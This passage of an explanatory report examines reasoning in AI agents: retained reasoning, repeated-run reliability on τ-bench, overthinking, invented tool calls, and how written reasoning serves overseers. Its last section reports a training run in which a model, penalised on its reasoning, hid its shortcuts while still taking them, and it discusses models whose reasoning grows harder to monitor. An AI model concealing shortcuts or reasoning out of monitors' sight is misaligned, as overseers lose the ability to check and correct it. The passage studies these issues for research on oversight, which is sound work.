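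A developer could reduce the mismatch by deleting earlier reasoning from a random part of the training data, then testing the same model with and without that reasoning in its history. MiniMax already does something similar with instructions. It collects example trajectories under a detailed prompt, then leaves out parts of that prompt during training so that the model learns to follow the guidance even when the prompt omits it. Its reinforcement learning also supports agents that shorten or rewrite their histories, so the M2 models may have trained on some histories with missing text.

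For people who use M2 as it is, the advice is still to keep the reasoning, because the right comparison for them, S(K, K) − S(K, D), favours it. Anthropic likewise requires developers to send Claude's thinking back to it while it is using tools. The overstatement matters for the broader claim that keeping old reasoning makes agents reliable. In the file-locking task, for instance, writing new reasoning prevented far more violations than keeping the old reasoning.

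### Repeated runs

MiniMax attributes M2's reliability to retained reasoning, but its figures are average scores. A test Anthropic published in 2025 measures reliability more directly because it includes repeated runs with and without thinking. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which lets the model write down a thought between actions without affecting the environment. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent has to change or cancel bookings according to a complicated policy. The table shows pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed.

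| Setting | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 33.2% | 20.6% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 25.4% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| Think tool with a special prompt | 58.4% | 44.4% | 38.4% | 35.6% | 34.0% |

Extended thinking is Claude's built-in reasoning mode. The special prompt contained instructions to use the tool before acting on new information, for example to list the rules that apply to the request, and examples of such reasoning.

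The think tool alone raised average success by seven points but left pass^5 at 10%. To see why, we can work out how many tasks the agent solved in all five runs, in some, or in none. The airline test has 50 tasks, so a pass^5 of 10% means the agent solved five of them in every run. Pass^4 is a sum over the tasks divided by 50. Each of those five tasks adds 1 to the sum, and a task solved four times adds C(4, 4) / C(5, 4), or 1/5. Without the think tool, the sum is 50 × 0.116 = 5.8. The five tasks account for 5, so the other 0.8 must come from four tasks solved exactly four times. Repeating this down to k = 1 gives the full distribution.

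| Setting | Solved in all five runs | Solved in one to four runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Think tool | 5 | 32 | 13 |
| Extended thinking | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Think tool with a special prompt | 17 | 27 | 6 |

With the tool alone, the agent sometimes solved tasks it had never solved before, but the number it solved every time did not increase. Extended thinking raised that number by three, which could be chance. The special prompt raised it by twelve, a large improvement in reliability. Even so, 27 of the 50 tasks still had mixed results, slightly more than without thinking. The agent succeeded much more often, but for about half the tasks a user still could not have predicted whether the next run would work.

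It is unclear how much of the improvement came from thinking. Anthropic did not report results for the special prompt without the tool, so the prompt's list of things to check may have helped by itself. The company also developed the prompt for the same kind of task it tested. In the retail part of τ-bench, the think tool without a special prompt raised average success only from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic's description of the airline test gives averages of 57.0% for the best setting and 37.0% for no thinking, but its table gives 58.4% and 33.2%.

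Examples in a prompt can badly distort results on this benchmark. *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard hosted at Princeton, withdrew the results of one type of agent in December 2025 because the agent's demonstration file contained tasks from the test. Anthropic's prompt shows no sign of this fault, but the case is a good reason to repeat such comparisons on tasks that the prompt's writer has not seen.

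Outside tests cover more kinds of reliability but do not isolate the effect of thinking. Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety to compare different models, and found that reliability has improved slowly. Because newer models differ from older ones in size, data and training as well as in how much they reason, this finding does not show that thinking fails to help. However, it makes it unlikely that the spread of reasoning models has solved the reliability problem. Running one model with thinking on and off, and reporting all twelve measures, would be more informative.

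Repeated runs could also test an agent's reasoning. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes checking whether the key claims in that reasoning agree from one run to the next. Suppose an airline agent correctly refuses a refund five times, citing the non-refundable fare twice and the missed deadline three times. Its pass^5 on this task is perfect. But if those reasons determine its decisions, a customer with the same fare whose deadline has not passed might get a refund in some runs and not in others.

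### Overthinking, invented tools and delay

Agents can also predict what an action will do instead of trying it. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron and colleagues analysed about 4,000 attempts at software tasks and had an AI judge score how far each agent relied on its own predictions instead of feedback from the environment. Some agents planned at length without acting. Others issued several actions at once without waiting for the first result, or gave up because they expected to fail. Higher scores correlated with lower success, and the judge gave models trained to reason higher scores than other models.

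A difficult task can cause both long deliberation and failure, so this correlation does not show that overthinking caused the failures. The costs are easier to interpret. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks at high reasoning effort, for about $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for about $400. Running the low-effort version twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3%, for about $800. More reasoning therefore helped o1 on average, but choosing between two low-effort attempts achieved most of the same gain for less money.

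Reasoning training may also make agents more likely to call tools that do not exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested models on requests for which they had either no tool or only unsuitable ones. As reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning, the model invented more tool calls, even when the training consisted of mathematics problems that involved no tools. Simply switching a model from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect. Training the model to prefer honest responses reduced the number of invented calls but made the model less capable.

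These tests contain only requests that the model cannot fulfil with its tools, so they give little evidence of how often invented calls occur in ordinary use. If an agent calls a tool that does not exist, the software around it can return an error, and the agent can try something else. Calling an unsuitable tool is more dangerous, because the call may go through and change something the user did not ask the agent to change.

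Finally, thinking takes time, and keeping the text makes later steps more expensive. If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning per step, after 100 steps it has 50,000 tokens of old reasoning, about a quarter of M2's context window. Unless the system stores its earlier computations, it will also have reread old reasoning amounting to

500 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) ≈ 2.5 million tokens.

Storing those computations avoids most of that work, but the text still takes up space that the agent may need for observations.

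Developers have started to control how much agents think, both in training and in use. MiniMax rewards its M2 models for finishing a task quickly compared with a reference time. The reward is mainly meant to encourage agents to run tools in parallel, but it also favours shorter reasoning. Anthropic lets some models decide when and how much to think, within a level of effort that the customer sets. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for overseeing AI systems in use, notes that this setting is coarse and that customers can't predict exactly when the model will think.

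### Reasoning as a record for overseers

Written reasoning can be useful to people even if it doesn't help the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Reasoning is valuable evidence because a person or another model can read it before the agent acts.

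In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They give two reasons why monitoring can work. The first is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, which agrees with the theoretical limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass. The second is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Only the first reason gives any guarantee, and it applies only to tasks that are hard enough. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider how their training and design decisions affect it.

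According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is a lower standard than faithfulness, because an incomplete rationale can still help a reader predict what the agent will do.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning may not show everything people want to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from the reasons it behaved as it did. For example, an agent that compares twenty suppliers may need to write down every price to find the cheapest. A reader can then check the calculation, but it may not show what led the agent to consider only those twenty suppliers.

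How much an agent needs the written reasoning also depends on the model. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. A high score is a warning sign because it suggests that the model depends less on what it writes. The second, controllability, is how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning should contain. A high score here is also a warning sign, because it suggests that the model can shape its reasoning more deliberately.

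They found that models reason better without writing when their base model, the version before any fine-tuning, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token) ),

where the sum runs over N tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Since lowering this number is the basic aim of pretraining, the ability to reason without writing tends to improve along with the model. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase controllability.

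Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning, but they call both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when working as an agent. The evidence on controllability is also mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that controllability was low and fell quickly with more post-training (the training after pretraining, which includes reinforcement learning) and with longer reasoning. Both results could be right if different kinds of post-training affect controllability differently.

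*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to work without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish both figures for their models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), based on the UK institute's own pre-release tests, also reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

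*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers had criticised Astra, a model OpenAI has released, for doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written, with Korbak, the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a format for these reports. It lists five conditions that must all hold before reading the reasoning can prevent harm, and suggests an indicator for each. The last condition is that the monitor notices the problem. If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest condition to fail shows where monitoring first broke down.

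Developers can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its behavior by training on it. In a small Google training run, a penalty on the written reasoning led the model to mention its shortcuts less often but not to take fewer of them. MiniMax rewards its M2 models for "well-structured intermediate reasoning steps", partly to make it clearer which steps led to success. The company also presents M2's reasoning as a way to explain failures, but it reports no test of whether the reward changes what the reasoning reveals.

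Many customers cannot read the full record of an agent's reasoning. When *Beyond Training* checked the documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could return full reasoning or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models showed neither by default. An agent can therefore use its earlier reasoning at every step without the person responsible for the agent ever seeing it.

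A reader who sees only a summary of an agent's reasoning can also miss mistakes in it. Suppose an airline's agent cancels the wrong booking because one sentence of its reasoning gets a date wrong. The summary might say only that the agent checked the customer's bookings and cancelled the one requested, which hides a mistake that the full reasoning would have revealed. The experiments that edited or swapped an agent's reasoning tested the text that the model reads, so their results do not show how far a customer can rely on the summary.
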